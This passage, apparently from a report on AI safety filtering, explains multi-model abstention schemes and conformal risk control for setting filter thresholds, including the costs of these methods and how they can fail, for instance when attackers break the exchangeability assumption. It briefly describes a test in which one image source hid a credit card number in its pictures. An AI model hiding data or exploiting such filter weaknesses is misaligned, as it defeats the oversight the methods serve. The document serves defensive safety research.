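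How often the system abstains depends on how much the safe models agree. The abstention rate over R rounds is (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is the chance of releasing an answer in one round. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of the two probabilities they give each answer. If the two safe models in the example have an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, and the system abstains at most 35% of the time with ten rounds. Lowering this maximum to 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the limit on risk to 44 in a million.

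Long answers are a serious problem because the overlap between two language models can shrink exponentially with length. If this overlap, Z, were one in a million, the system would need about 700,000 rounds to answer half the time, and the upper limit on risk would be 70%. The method seems better suited to short answers, such as yes or no, a number or a chemical formula.

Kalai and colleagues ran a small test with images. One of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures, and the system released none of those pictures in 30 trials. It abstained in 37% of trials with one round and in none with four. But the other two sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly, and two independently developed models would agree much less. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), proposes recording how often each model's answers fail to pass, to identify models that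 are unsafe for a particular task.

### Setting a filter's threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing how strict a filter should be. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with n labelled examples. For a filter, each example could be a prompt with the model's answer and a label for whether the answer is harmful. The loss is 1 if the filter lets a harmful answer through and 0 otherwise. If S is the number of harmful answers that a given threshold lets through, the developer picks the least strict threshold for which

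(S + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The probability of showing a harmful answer to the next prompt is then at most α. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the next answer is harmful and gets through.

The guarantee needs no assumptions about the model or the quality of the filter, but the extra 1 means that rare harms require many labelled examples. For an α of one in a million, a developer needs at least 999,999, and with that minimum the filter must let no harmful answers through. With fewer examples, the developer can satisfy the guarantee only by refusing everything. With ten million, the filter may let nine harmful answers through. The rule of three required about three million clean trials for the same rate. Conformal risk control needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the sets of examples the developer might have collected, while the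 rule of three gives 95% confidence. Both concern harm as the labels define it, so a judge's labelling mistakes affect both.

The method also assumes that a stricter threshold never lets more harm through. This is true of a filter that only blocks answers, but it can fail for one that makes the model try again, because a stricter threshold might reject a harmless first answer and release a harmful second one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this assumption the actual risk can be almost anything. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead requires the chosen threshold to be stable, meaning roughly that it hardly changes when one example is added or removed.

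Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the least that any such guarantee can cost. If a model's answers are bad with probability μ and the target is α, the system must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of prompts. For a model that extracts names from text with an error rate of 24%, reaching 10% means abstaining at least 15.6% of the time. For rare harms this minimum is tiny. Going from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ requires abstaining on only 9 prompts in a million, if the filter ranks answers perfectly. A real filter will block many more because of its false alarms.

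The assumption most likely to fail in deployment is that new prompts resemble the labelled ones. Formally, the labelled examples and the new prompt must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025), which applies the method to safety limits for language models, also depends on this assumption. Attackers and changes in ordinary users' habits can break it, as they can for forecasts from a small test. Kotte tested thresholds set on one dataset by using them on another where the model's error rate was above the target. The system's error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases, although the targets were 5% to 40%, far easier to check than one in a million.
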